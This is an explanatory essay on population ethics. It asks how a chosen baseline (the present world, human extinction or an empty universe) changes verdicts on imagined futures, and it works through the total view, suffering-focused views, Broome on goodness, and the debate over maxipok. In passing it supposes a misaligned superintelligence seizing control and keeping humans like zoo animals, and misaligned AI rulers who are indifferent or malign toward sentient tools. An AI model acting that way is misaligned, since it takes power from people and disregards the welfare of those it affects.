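# Choosing a baseline for judging imagined futures: the present world, human extinction or an empty universe

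## Three things a future can be compared with

People who write about the long-term future often call an imagined future good, bad or worse than nothing. Each of these judgments compares that future with a baseline, another state of affairs that the writer may leave unstated. The three most common baselines are the world as it is now, the world as it would be if humanity died out, and a universe with no one in it. Most of the careful work on them comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that studies how to evaluate populations of different sizes.

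One future can earn a different verdict against each baseline. Suppose that in three hundred years a single stable government runs the Earth. Its citizens live comfortably, and the large underclass that keeps them comfortable lives badly. Someone who adds up all the happiness in that future and subtracts all the suffering gets exactly zero. Suppose also that today's mix of good and bad, if it simply went on, would come to more than zero, and that on an Earth without humans the wild animals would feel more pain than pleasure. Then this future is worse than today, better than extinction and no better than nothing. Two people could argue about it all evening, one calling it a disaster and the other a relief, while agreeing on every fact and every value. (The supposition about animals is open to doubt. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*,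 reviews the arguments that suffering predominates in nature and finds them far from conclusive.)

### The three baselines

A future extends over time, so a fair comparison must extend today's world over time as well. The result is the prolonged present, a future in which today's mix of good and bad continues. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) describes something close to it, a "status quo trajectory" on which civilization stays broadly as it is into the distant future. Baum and colleagues think such a trajectory is unlikely to last, so the prolonged present works better as a baseline than as a forecast.

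It is also unclear who counts as part of the present world. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery every year, and suspect that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. Leaving these animals out means comparing the future with a much better present. Some writers also use "baseline" or "status quo" to mean an action. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, the terms mean wasting the time or money one controls, and the future that follows may look nothing like today.

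The extinction baseline is what the universe would contain if humanity died out soon, including whatever else might arise in it. It is the hardest of the three to define, and Mogensen examines it at length. It needs a date, because he compares histories that share our past and differ in whether humans have died out by some chosen time. Humans who survive until that time need not die out the day after, so even if the date is early, the histories in which they survive may include a very long future. The baseline also needs a rule about who counts as human. Many of us would hesitate to call it extinction if no human bodies remained but billions of minds, copied long ago from scans of people and still much like ours, ran on computers.

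An engineered pandemic that killed every person would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, because diseases cross less easily between genetically distant species. If human extinction of this kind is the baseline, the future is being compared with a world that probably still has many animals in it.

Comparing extinction with survival also requires specifying what survival would involve. If one imagines the fatal event falling just short of killing everyone, the survivors struggle on for a while and then die, so extinction seems to be almost no loss. Mogensen instead imagines the cause of the catastrophe removed as completely as possible and the rest of history unchanged, an approach borrowed from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work on the harm of an individual's death. This works well enough for an asteroid but badly for climate change, because much of the warming has already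 happened and one cannot sensibly imagine it away.

A future in which humans survive can also have very little value. Forethought describes a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not want) that takes control and creates a future of near-zero value, but keeps humans alive much as people keep giant pandas. Someone who judged futures only by whether humans survive would wrongly count this one as good.

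The empty universe, one that never contains any being with welfare, is a less simple baseline than it looks, because it could still contain other things that might have value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a world that contains only a stunning Vermeer. If the painting has aesthetic value with nobody there to see it, that world has some value. Welfarists, who think welfare is the only value, will rank it equal to a void. A universe in which no one ever lives also differs from one in which no one lives from now on, and only the second is still possible.

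### Welfare, and the views that rank outcomes

Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. It can be negative, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone who is and will remain in terrible agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and defenders of an objective list add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that these theories have similar practical implications today but could have very different ones in a future where minds can be designed. A world full of machines in constant bliss, without autonomy or growth, might be close to perfect for a hedonist and nearly worthless by the objective list. On the most common view, a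 single account of welfare applies to every being whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems.

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, stresses that these outcomes are whole histories of the universe, from the remote past to the remote future, rather than states of the world at a moment. The usual method is to describe each outcome by who exists in it and how much lifetime welfare each of them has, and to hold fixed other possible values, such as whether people get what they deserve. An axiology only ranks outcomes, so someone can rank one world above another and still think it wrong to bring the better one about by killing or deceit.

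The simplest axiology is the total view, or totalism: the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. If the lives in an outcome have welfare levels *w*₁, *w*₂, … *w*ₙ, its value is

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

and enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. The sum makes sense only once someone has said which level counts as zero, usually the point at which a life becomes worth living. Totalism gives a very direct reason to want a large and happy future, since one more good life always adds the same amount however many there are already. It also leads to what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives there is a better one, if it is large enough, in which no life is more than barely worth living. Critical-level views try to block this by subtracting a fixed amount *c*, the critical level, from every life before adding up. A life then improves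 the world only if its welfare is above *c*. Greaves points out the price, which is that adding people whose lives are worth living, but only just, now makes the world worse.

Suffering-focused views give extra weight or strict priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. Knutsson and Vinding, who defend such views, say that the group has no sharp boundary and that its members usually care most about severe suffering. Negative utilitarianism is at the strict end. Mogensen defines it as the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains a greater sum of ill-being, the negative side of welfare, regardless of how much happiness it contains. Milder versions also count happiness but require more than one unit of it to make up for one unit of suffering. Some people who give suffering this priority also accept duties and rights that don't depend on adding up happiness and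 suffering.

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that strict negative utilitarianism would count the instant and painless death of everyone as an improvement. Mogensen replies that the argument as stated leaves out animals, so it shows at most that an end to *all* beings with welfare would be desirable. Knutsson and Vinding reply that someone can think an empty world would be best without thinking that anyone may destroy this one. They themselves find empty space "flawless", with nothing missing from it. According to Mogensen, few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously. But he finds something compelling in the idea behind it, that suffering calls for a response in a way that absent pleasure does not, and he sees versions of that idea in many views that philosophers do take seriously.

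### From now on, or all of history

The claim that life is worse than nothing can mean either that the future will be worse than no future, or that all of history, including the past, will have been worse than if no one had ever lived. Mogensen considers only the first claim and sets aside Schopenhauer's remark that it would have been better if the sun had produced as little life on the Earth as on the moon.

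Knutsson (2016), in *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?*, treats the past, the present, the future and the whole as separate cases. He finds it plausible, and even modest, to claim that history so far has been worse than an empty world. Parfit weakly favored the opposite view of human history, but granted that this might be wishful thinking.

On the total view, history as a whole can be worse than an empty universe even when the future is better than no future. Let *P* be the value of everything so far and *F* the value of everything to come. All of history is better than an empty universe if *P* + *F* is above zero. The future is better than no future if *P* + *F* is above *P*, that is, if *F* is above zero. If the past was dreadful, at −100, and the future will be worth 40, history as a whole comes to −60, and it would have been better had no one ever lived. But stopping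 now would leave the total at −100, which is worse still. Parfit concluded, in a passage that Knutsson quotes and accepts, that even if the past was so bad that no future could redeem it, this gives no reason to give up on a good future. The past is still of some practical use as evidence of what the future may be like. It would also matter to anyone who could run history again, for instance in a detailed simulation.

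The past cancels out on the total view because that view adds up welfare, but it does not cancel out on averagism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose a past of 100 lives with an average welfare of 3 is followed by a future of 20 lives with an average of 2. Even if every new life is good, the average over all of history falls from 3 to about 2.83, so averagism implies that history would have been better without them. An averagist therefore cannot judge the future without forming an opinion about the past, which seems strange.

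### A running example

The five worlds below are hypothetical, and none of their numbers are estimates. *H* is the total happiness in a world from now on, *S* is the total suffering in the same unit, and *N* is the number of lives. The last column, *H* minus *S*, is each world's value on the total view.

| World | What it contains | *H* | *S* | *N* | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged Present | Today's mix of good and bad, continued | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
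| Indifferent World | An orderly world run by agents who ignore the welfare of their sentient tools | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mindless World | Orderly machinery with no one in it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malign World | A world whose rulers want some of its inhabitants to suffer | 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1,900 |
| Empty universe | No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sentient tools are beings with welfare whom someone creates or keeps because they are useful. Indifferent agents give no weight to the welfare of other beings. Malign agents want some beings to suffer, for its own sake or as a means to something else. An indifferent or malign ruler could be a human or a misaligned AI system.

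On the total view, the Indifferent World has more than twelve times the value of the Prolonged Present, but only because it contains more lives. An averagist would reverse the order, since the average value per life is 2 in the Prolonged Present and 0.5 in the Indifferent World. With a critical level of 0.5, the value of the Indifferent World falls to 500 − (1,000 × 0.5) = 0, while the Prolonged Present still has 30. A strict negative utilitarian looks only at the suffering column, and so ranks the two worlds with no one in them highest and the Indifferent World below the Prolonged Present.

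The totals also leave out how happiness and suffering are distributed. The Indifferent World's row could describe a thousand lives, each with one unit of happiness and half a unit of suffering. It could also describe five hundred lives of pure happiness at +2 and five hundred of pure suffering at −1. A totalist would value these two worlds equally, but many other people would want to know which one it was before judging it.

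Human extinction has no row because it could leave any of several worlds. If machines killed everyone and kept running without being sentient, and no animals survived, it would leave the Mindless World. If the machines or their owners went on to make sentient tools, it could leave the Indifferent World or the Malign World. On the total view, the Indifferent World is 500 better than an extinction that leaves the Mindless World and 2,400 better than one that leaves the Malign World. Calling a future "better than extinction" therefore means little without saying which world extinction would leave.

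A careful judge therefore works in order, since each step needs what the previous one supplied:

1. Describe the future without using any words of praise or blame. Who exists in it, how many are they, how long do they live and what are their lives like? "Orderly" is true of both the Indifferent World and the Mindless World, and tells the judge almost nothing about either.
2. Fix the zero and the unit: which life counts as neutral, and how much happiness or suffering makes one unit.
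3. Choose the comparison and spell it out, whether that is the present with or without its animals, extinction with or without successors, or emptiness from now on as against emptiness from the start.
4. Apply a moral view, such as the total view or a suffering-focused one, and only then say "better" or "worse".
5. Allow for uncertainty about which future will arrive and about which moral view is correct. Mogensen counts both kinds, though he notes that some philosophers deny that doubt about morality itself has any bearing on what one ought to choose.

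## What a baseline changes in a verdict, and what it leaves alone

### "Better than" and "good"

A totalist can rank the worlds of the running example from best to worst without calling any of them good. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that such a ranking leaves nothing out, because someone who knew which alternative was better in every pair would know all there is to know about goodness. That includes amounts of goodness, since Broome counts how much better one thing is than another as a fact about betterness.

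His argument starts from ordinary speech. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that things would have gone worse if you had forgotten it. "Good" here means "better than the obvious standard", and for an action that standard is what would otherwise have happened. A whole future rarely has an obvious standard, so each listener supplies one.

Broome treats death in the same way. Thomas Nagel had asked whether it is terrible to die at 82. Broome answers that it is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and that there is no further fact about whether it is bad. He also points out that something can be bad without containing anything bad. If a computer glitch keeps you from learning that you won a lottery prize, you feel nothing, but the glitch is bad for you if the prize would have given you pleasure. The Mindless World likewise contains no suffering, but on the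 total view it is 40 worse than the Prolonged Present.

The reduction would fail if goodness had an absolute zero, as width does. "The Mississippi is wide" means only that it is wider than a typical river, but "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower, so it can't be fully expressed as a comparison. Broome expects that any zero of goodness would lie somewhere in the middle of the ranking, like the zero of attractiveness, which has pandas above it and repellent things below.

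Lives are the most likely candidate for having a natural zero. Pleasure and pain each have one, which is none at all, so a life with neither (an "empty life") looks like a natural zero for lives. Broome suspects that Parfit had something like this in mind when he wrote about lives worth living. A good life would then be one better than an empty life, and the zero would come from what lives contain.

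Broome's reply, adapted from an argument by G. E. Moore, concerns a person who is unconscious for her whole life. One can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived, and might plausibly answer yes. But that answer implies that her life was bad, even though an empty life has a value of exactly zero. Broome concludes that well-being has a natural zero and that goodness doesn't. To find out whether a life is a good addition to the world, one has to compare a world with that life to a world without it.

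This seems right, at least for whole worlds. Someone who wants an absolute zero for worlds has to say which world has zero value, and will almost certainly choose the empty universe, which is already one of the baselines being compared.

Some philosophers still resist the reduction on logical grounds. Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, notes that earlier attempts to define "good" in terms of "better" rule out some reasonable theories of value by definition. If "good" meant "better than something neutral", nobody could coherently hold that some things are good and nothing is neutral. Erik Carlson has proposed definitions that he thinks avoid the problem, but judging by his title, Gustafsson is not persuaded. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, asks whether one thing could be better than another when neither has any value. He imagines a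 worthless status quo that almost any change would improve, provided the change brought nothing bad, even if the result were also worthless. He is inclined to think this is possible, but doesn't claim to have settled it. Neither dispute affects how futures rank against each other.

Anything better than a good outcome must itself be good, and this principle linking "good" and "better than" matters in practice. Nebel (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the transitivity of better than*, shows that some well-known arguments against the transitivity of "better than" would also refute this principle. If "good" means "better than the baseline", the principle follows from transitivity, because a future better than a good one must also be better than the baseline.

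Calling one world good and another bad implies that the first is better only if both are judged against the same baseline. Suppose a totalist calls the Prolonged Present good compared with an empty universe, then calls the Indifferent World bad compared with the best future she can imagine. Both verdicts are correct against their baselines, even though the Indifferent World is the better of the two.

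### Moving the zero

Suppose a value function *V* gives every future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. A positive affine transformation replaces *V* with

*V′* = *aV* + *b*, where *a* is above 0.

Here *b* moves the zero and *a* changes the size of the unit. For any two futures A and B,

*V′*(A) − *V′*(B) = *a* × [*V*(A) − *V*(B)].

The *b* cancels, and because *a* is positive, the difference keeps its sign. So if A was better than B before, it still is. The same holds for gambles, since the expected value of *aV* + *b* is *a* times the expected value of *V*, plus *b*.

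To make the Prolonged Present the zero of the running example, subtract 40 from everything:

| World | Zero at the empty universe | Zero at the Prolonged Present |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent World | 500 | 460 |
| Prolonged Present | 40 | 0 |
| Mindless World | 0 | −40 |
| Empty universe | 0 | −40 |
| Malign World | −1,900 | −1,940 |

Changing the baseline keeps the futures in the same order but changes the ratios between their values. In the left-hand column, the Indifferent World is 12.5 times as good as the Prolonged Present. In the right-hand column, the Indifferent World is worth 460 and the Prolonged Present 0, so there is no such ratio. Any claim that one future is so many times as good as another therefore depends on which baseline is set to zero.

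Ratios between *differences* do stay the same when the baseline changes. In both columns, the step from the Prolonged Present up to the Indifferent World is 11.5 times the step from the empty universe up to the Prolonged Present. The LessWrong entry *utility function* illustrates this with ice cream. The numbers show only that the gap between vanilla and chocolate is, say, 60% of the gap between no ice cream and vanilla. Doubling all the numbers or adding 5 to each would not change any choice.

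This freedom does not extend to the zero for a single life. A critical level moves that zero and so subtracts more from a world with more lives, which is why a critical level of 0.5 put the Indifferent World below the Prolonged Present.

So philosophers argue about where to set the zero for lives, though the same argument about the zero of a value function would make no sense. Broome came to set it above the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. Bykvist (2007) objects that Broome's theory then implies either the Repugnant Conclusion or the sadistic conclusion, that adding miserable lives can be better than adding lives worth living. With a critical level of 0.5, for example, a thousand extra lives at +0.1 lower the total by 400, while ten extra lives at −10 lower it by only 105. Bykvist would set the zero at a life that is neutral for the person living it and accept the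 Repugnant Conclusion as the lesser evil.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to put numbers on futures. They consider only moral views that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility theory. On such a view, any two prospects are comparable and "better than" is transitive. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Mixing the same third prospect into two others never changes which is better. Given these axioms, one can assign numbers to futures so that the better of two prospects always has the higher expected value.

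The axioms fix these numbers only up to a positive affine transformation, so two of them can be chosen freely. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor, and 1 to a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future between the two has the value *p* if it is as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and otherwise leads to extinction. A future above 0.9 counts as near-best, and one above 0.5 as mostly great.

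Suppose that the best feasible future would be worth 1,000,000 on the total view and that extinction would leave no one. The Prolonged Present then scores 0.00004, so it is as good as a 1 in 25,000 chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The Indifferent World scores 0.0005, equivalent to a 1 in 2,000 chance. The Malign World is worse than extinction, so its score comes from finding a gamble that is as good as extinction. That gamble gives about a 0.19% chance of the best feasible future and the Malign World otherwise, which puts the Malign World at about −0.0019.

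All three worlds are "near zero" on this scale, but the Indifferent World is still 12.5 times as good as the Prolonged Present, and the Malign World is horrifying. They look close together only because the unit is so large, just as the heights of a mouse and a man would if measured in light years.

The same thing happens to futures most people would be delighted to get. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise and with hardly any suffering among animals or machines. As an illustration, they score it at 0.8 on the view that value levels off and 0.0001 on the view that it doesn't. The second figure may even be too high. Forethought estimates that around 10²² star systems are within reach, so if value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use, a utopia around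 one star would score closer to 10⁻²².

A low score like this doesn't mean that a future is nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many of the futures far down their scale would be wonderful "in absolute terms". On Broome's account that phrase needs a standard of comparison, and the present world seems the obvious one. But a low score does imply a willingness to gamble. If only a narrow range of futures comes anywhere near the top, Moorhouse and MacAskill say, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

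The worry about using gambles to measure value is an old one. According to Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the sizes of their utility numbers had any normative significance, and most advocates of their theory agreed. Leonard Savage warned against confusing these numbers with the older idea of utility, which doesn't involve risk, and Kenneth Arrow called that older idea meaningless. The worry applies here because a person's choices among gambles may reflect both how good she thinks the outcomes are and how much she dislikes risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid it by including the gambles in their definition of "twice as good". That definition is perfectly good, but a reader who means something else by "twice as good" can't assume that the numbers match that meaning.

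### Are futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Much of the interest in this scale comes from a rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

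William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, writing for Forethought in 2026, argue against maxipok with a hypothetical case. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. The world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would make all later civilization 5% less valuable. If extinction has a value of 0 and survival without the world government has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Yet following maxipok would mean forming it.

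They split the effect of an action *x* into two parts:

ΔEV = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript b marks the baseline action, which here is leaving things as they are. For the world government, the formula gives 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. The formula works only if catastrophe has a value of zero. If it has some other value *c*, *K*_b in the first term becomes *K*_b − *c*, so the worse a catastrophe would be, the more value it is worth giving up to avoid one.

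Maxipok would be a sound guide if the future were dichotomous, because the second part would then hardly ever matter. MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" for the claim that, whatever we do, the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value. If so, the only useful thing to do would be to make the very high value more likely.

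One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that good societies may go on improving. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time, so that any society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would end up at 90% or more. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might find out what is good and not care, or avoid finding out in case it changed his mind. They also consider the argument that the immensely rich people of the future might spend nearly everything on doing good, because the desire for personal comforts weakens as people get richer and the desire to do good may not. But other desires may not weaken either. Some people might want cosmic resources as a collector wants stamps, and others might build endless temples to their own god.

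Dichotomy might also hold if value had a low ceiling, because most surviving civilizations would then end up close to it. Common sense offers some support, since few of us would trade the common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But MacAskill and Assadi think badness has no floor. A hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad, so terrible futures would be spread over a vast range instead of clustering near zero. A low ceiling without a floor also implies, alarmingly, that even a minuscule chance of the very worst future would make human survival bad in expectation.

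The last argument is about efficiency. The best use of matter and energy may yield over a thousand times as much value as nearly any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If they are right about the gap, a future would be either full of valorium or almost worthless by comparison, but the evidence is thin and mixed, and they remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives as at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences might be far better than the rest. But how bright a light looks or how heavy a weight feels rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works the same way.

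Even if valorium exists, different groups might divide the universe. If one group used 30% of the resources to make valorium and the others made little of value, the future would be worth about 0.3, which falls in the gap that Dichotomy leaves empty. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone unsure whether the future is dichotomous should average over the possibilities, and that an average of clustered and spread-out distributions is itself spread out. They grant that this argument is too quick, because Dichotomy could dominate the average if the best futures would be far better supposing it is true than supposing it is false. Checking this requires putting different moral views on one scale.

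A defender of maxipok has some fair replies. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so a few cases where it goes wrong aren't enough to reject it unless some other rule does better. The defender can also make the weaker claim that most of the permanent changes that could make the future worse would remove over nine-tenths of its value, and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. The argument about division can also support maxipok. If thousands of groups each took a share, the good and bad shares would average out to much the same total every time, and survival would be the main thing left to influence. But that last reply works only if nobody can shift the average, and an early treaty on who may claim which star systems might well shift it.

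The weaker claim seems the more promising defense, but it depends on how bad the likeliest permanent mistakes would be, which nobody knows. It is also easy to lose track of the baseline in this dispute. If value rises in proportion to resources, the low cluster includes both the common-sense utopia and a world where a misaligned superintelligence keeps a few humans like giant pandas. Moving from that world to the utopia would add almost nothing on a scale that ends at the best feasible future. Someone who accepts Dichotomy can still agree that, measured from today, the move would be the difference between losing nearly everything and the greatest improvement in history.

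### When the baseline changes the choice

The baseline can also change what someone ought to choose if she gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose she can keep the Prolonged Present for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of the Indifferent World and a 90% chance of emptiness from now on. On the total view, the gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0 = 50, compared with 40 for the Prolonged Present. If the zero is moved to the present, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 460 − 0.9 × 40 = 10 and keeping the present is worth 0, so the gamble is still better by 10.

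If she now counts any loss from the present double, the gamble scores 0.1 × 460 − 0.9 × 80 = −26 against 0 for keeping the present, so she refuses it. Any loss weight above about 1.28 would have the same result.

Her refusal depends on which baseline she uses. If she measures from an empty universe, neither option involves a loss, and she accepts the gamble because it scores 50 and keeping the present scores 40. If she measures from the Indifferent World, because she has come to feel entitled to it, both options involve only losses. Keeping the present scores −920 and the gamble −900, so she accepts again. With losses doubled, she refuses for any baseline between about 11 and 300 on the original scale and accepts outside that range. Someone who expects nothing from the future and someone who expects a great deal from it will therefore both risk a present that a person attached to it would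 keep.

Extra weight on losses never changes the order of outcomes that are certain, because a bigger loss is still bigger after doubling. As long as her baseline stays fixed, her choices also satisfy all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. By the gamble-based definition, the emptiness that she calls a loss of 40 therefore has a value of −80 for her, with the present at 0. Her choices in gambles like this one can't show whether she thinks emptiness is 80 worse than the present or thinks it is 40 worse and gives losses double weight, which is the confusion Savage warned about.

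Something similar happens on bounded views, where value levels off as welfare grows. One example is the function *f*(*x*) = *x* / (|*x*| + 100), which never reaches 1. If *x* is the welfare that humanity adds to the universe, keeping the Prolonged Present scores 0.29 and the gamble scores 0.08, so someone with this view refuses the gamble. If *x* is instead the welfare in the whole universe, and alien civilizations already account for 10,000 of it, the gamble comes out slightly ahead, by 0.99015 to 0.99014, because the curve is almost straight over the short range that humanity can affect.

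Moorhouse and MacAskill see problems with both versions. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which is probably vast and full of other civilizations, the view works in practice much like one with no limit. Forethought adds that it seems absurd for the welfare of aliens or ancient societies to affect what we should do today. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the view can favor an option that gives the universe a lower chance of reaching any given level of value.

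On one kind of bounded view, moving the zero can change the ranking even of outcomes that are certain. This view applies *f* to happiness and suffering separately and then subtracts the second result from the first, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the more natural way to build in a limit. The Prolonged Present, with 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, scores 0.375 − 0.167, or about 0.21. The Indifferent World, with 1,000 and 500, scores 0.909 − 0.833, or about 0.08, so the Prolonged Present is better. If we instead count only the happiness and suffering beyond what the Prolonged Present contains, the Prolonged Present scores 0 by definition and the Indifferent World still scores about 0.08, so the Indifferent World is better.

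## Comparing a future with the world as it is

"The world as it is" can mean at least three things. A snapshot is the world at one moment, including its roughly eight billion people and how well their lives are going that year. The prolonged present is that world continued over time. The default course is what would happen if nobody intervened, and it may lead to a world nothing like today's.

A snapshot of the present shows only welfare per year, but a future's total welfare also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the Prolonged Present in the running example reaches its 40 units over 1,000 years, at 0.04 units a year. At that rate, it would total 800 units over 20,000 years, more than the Indifferent World's 500. So anyone who compares totals has to say how long the present would continue, and it is usually fairest to assume that it lasts as long as the other future.

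It is also unclear what should stay the same. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* distinguishes continuity in the state of civilization, in its trends, and in how those trends are changing. If the state continues, the world has about eight billion people forever. If the trend continues, the population keeps growing. But growth has been slowing, and if the slowing continues, the population levels off. Baum and colleagues use United Nations projections of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people in 2100, and would count any path within that range as the status quo. Current trends can also lead away from the status quo, and some forecasts of environmental collapse and transformative AI are extensions of those trends.

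### The present may not be an option

Baum and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anything like today's civilization will last. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Long before that, some catastrophe will probably end civilization if it stays as it is, judging by how often mass extinctions have happened. Farming and industry have already transformed the world, and technology and society are changing fast enough to make another major transformation likely fairly soon.

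They also present the opposing case, in which past upheavals are no guide to the future, civilization is tougher than it looks, and radical technology and space travel never arrive. They find this less likely, and warn that people living inside a status quo may easily overestimate how durable it is.

The argument that the status quo cannot last is very strong over millions of years. Over three centuries, the sun is irrelevant and the argument depends mostly on the pace of change. It also depends on how loosely one defines the status quo, since under a loose enough definition the status quo of 1800 has lasted until today.

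If the present can't last, a future can be worse than the prolonged present and still be the best one available. Suppose the prolonged present is worth 40 and a reform would lead to a future worth 30. Without the reform, there is a 25% chance that the present continues and a 75% chance of a collapse that leaves no one, which is worth 0. Not reforming then has an expected value of 10, so the reform is better by 20. We can still use the prolonged present to measure how much the reform would lose compared with today, but not to decide whether to reform.

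### Worse for each, better in total

On the total view, the Indifferent World beats the Prolonged Present by 460 only because it has more lives. Its average life is worth 0.5 instead of 2, so with twenty lives, as in the Prolonged Present, it would be worth 10, which is 30 less than the Prolonged Present. The other 980 lives add 490. With fewer than 80 lives, the Indifferent World would be worse in total as well as on average.

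People who imagine a future usually imagine living in it. "Would I rather be born there or here?" is a question about average welfare, at least for someone who might turn out to be anybody, and in this case the answer is clearly "here". The total view instead compares the combined welfare of twenty fairly good lives with that of a thousand meager ones. Either question is reasonable, but someone who says she adds up welfare and then rejects the Indifferent World because she wouldn't want to live there has switched from comparing totals to comparing averages.

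Suffering raises the same problem. The average life contains one unit of suffering in the Prolonged Present and half a unit in the Indifferent World, but the Indifferent World contains 25 times as much suffering in total. It therefore has less suffering than today if we compare averages and more if we compare totals.

### Two tests for attachment to the present

Even a well-defined comparison with today can be unfair, because people tend to like what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of its examples is a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered each group six combinations of reliability and price, including the one it already had. In the high-reliability group, 60.2%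 chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

No single experiment proves bias. In another study, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord grant that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which isn't irrational. But someone judging which of two worlds is better has to get the answer right, so she shouldn't favor one because she is fond of it.

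Their reversal test is meant to expose this bias. Imagine a future just like today except that people stay healthy until 160. A critic thinks it would be worse than today, because the old would cling to power and everyone would get bored. The test then goes as follows:

1. Identify what has changed. Here it is the length of a healthy life.
2. Ask about a change in the opposite direction. Would it be better if people stayed healthy only until forty?
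3. If the critic thinks that would be worse too, ask her why today's lifespan should happen to be better than both.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the test is that a quantity with many possible values usually has few local optima, meaning values from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

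The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to testing itself in this way. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that a life with no end in sight might be worth less, and wondered whether people already live too long. It then said that it wouldn't favor shorter lives and denied that the present average was ideal, but didn't explain why. Bostrom and Ord fairly criticize this omission.

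They consider four ways a critic can meet the challenge. One is that evolution may already have found the best value. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but evolution favors having descendants, which is often a poor guide to having a good life. Another is that the disruption of changing may outweigh the benefit. If everyone grew four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and the benefit would be small. Longer lives would also disrupt pensions and careers, but that would happen only once, and the extra years would be permanent.

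The critic can also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty favors keeping things as they are only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, and that people find it easier to picture the losses. The critic may also hold a person-affecting view, on which we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, but have no general reason to create happier people in their place. That view might justify indifference to longer lives for people not yet born, but it would hardly justify denying longer lives to people alive now.

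The double reversal test is designed to take account of all four replies at once. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with a poison in the water supply that mildly damages everyone's brain, and they suggest a similar case for lifespan:

1. Pollution is about to shorten healthy lives. A new treatment permanently slows aging, by just enough to cancel the effect. Should people take it? Nearly everyone would say yes.
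2. Many years later the pollution is about to clear. If nobody does anything, people will live much longer than they do today. Should they take up heavy smoking to keep their lives at the old length? Nearly everyone would say no.
3. If both answers are right, there is a strong case for the treatment even in a world that never had the pollution, because the result is the same: people with today's environment and slower aging.

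The test separates two meanings of "status quo", the current value and the default. Someone who thought today's lifespan was best would take the treatment at first and smoke later, because preserving that lifespan requires both.

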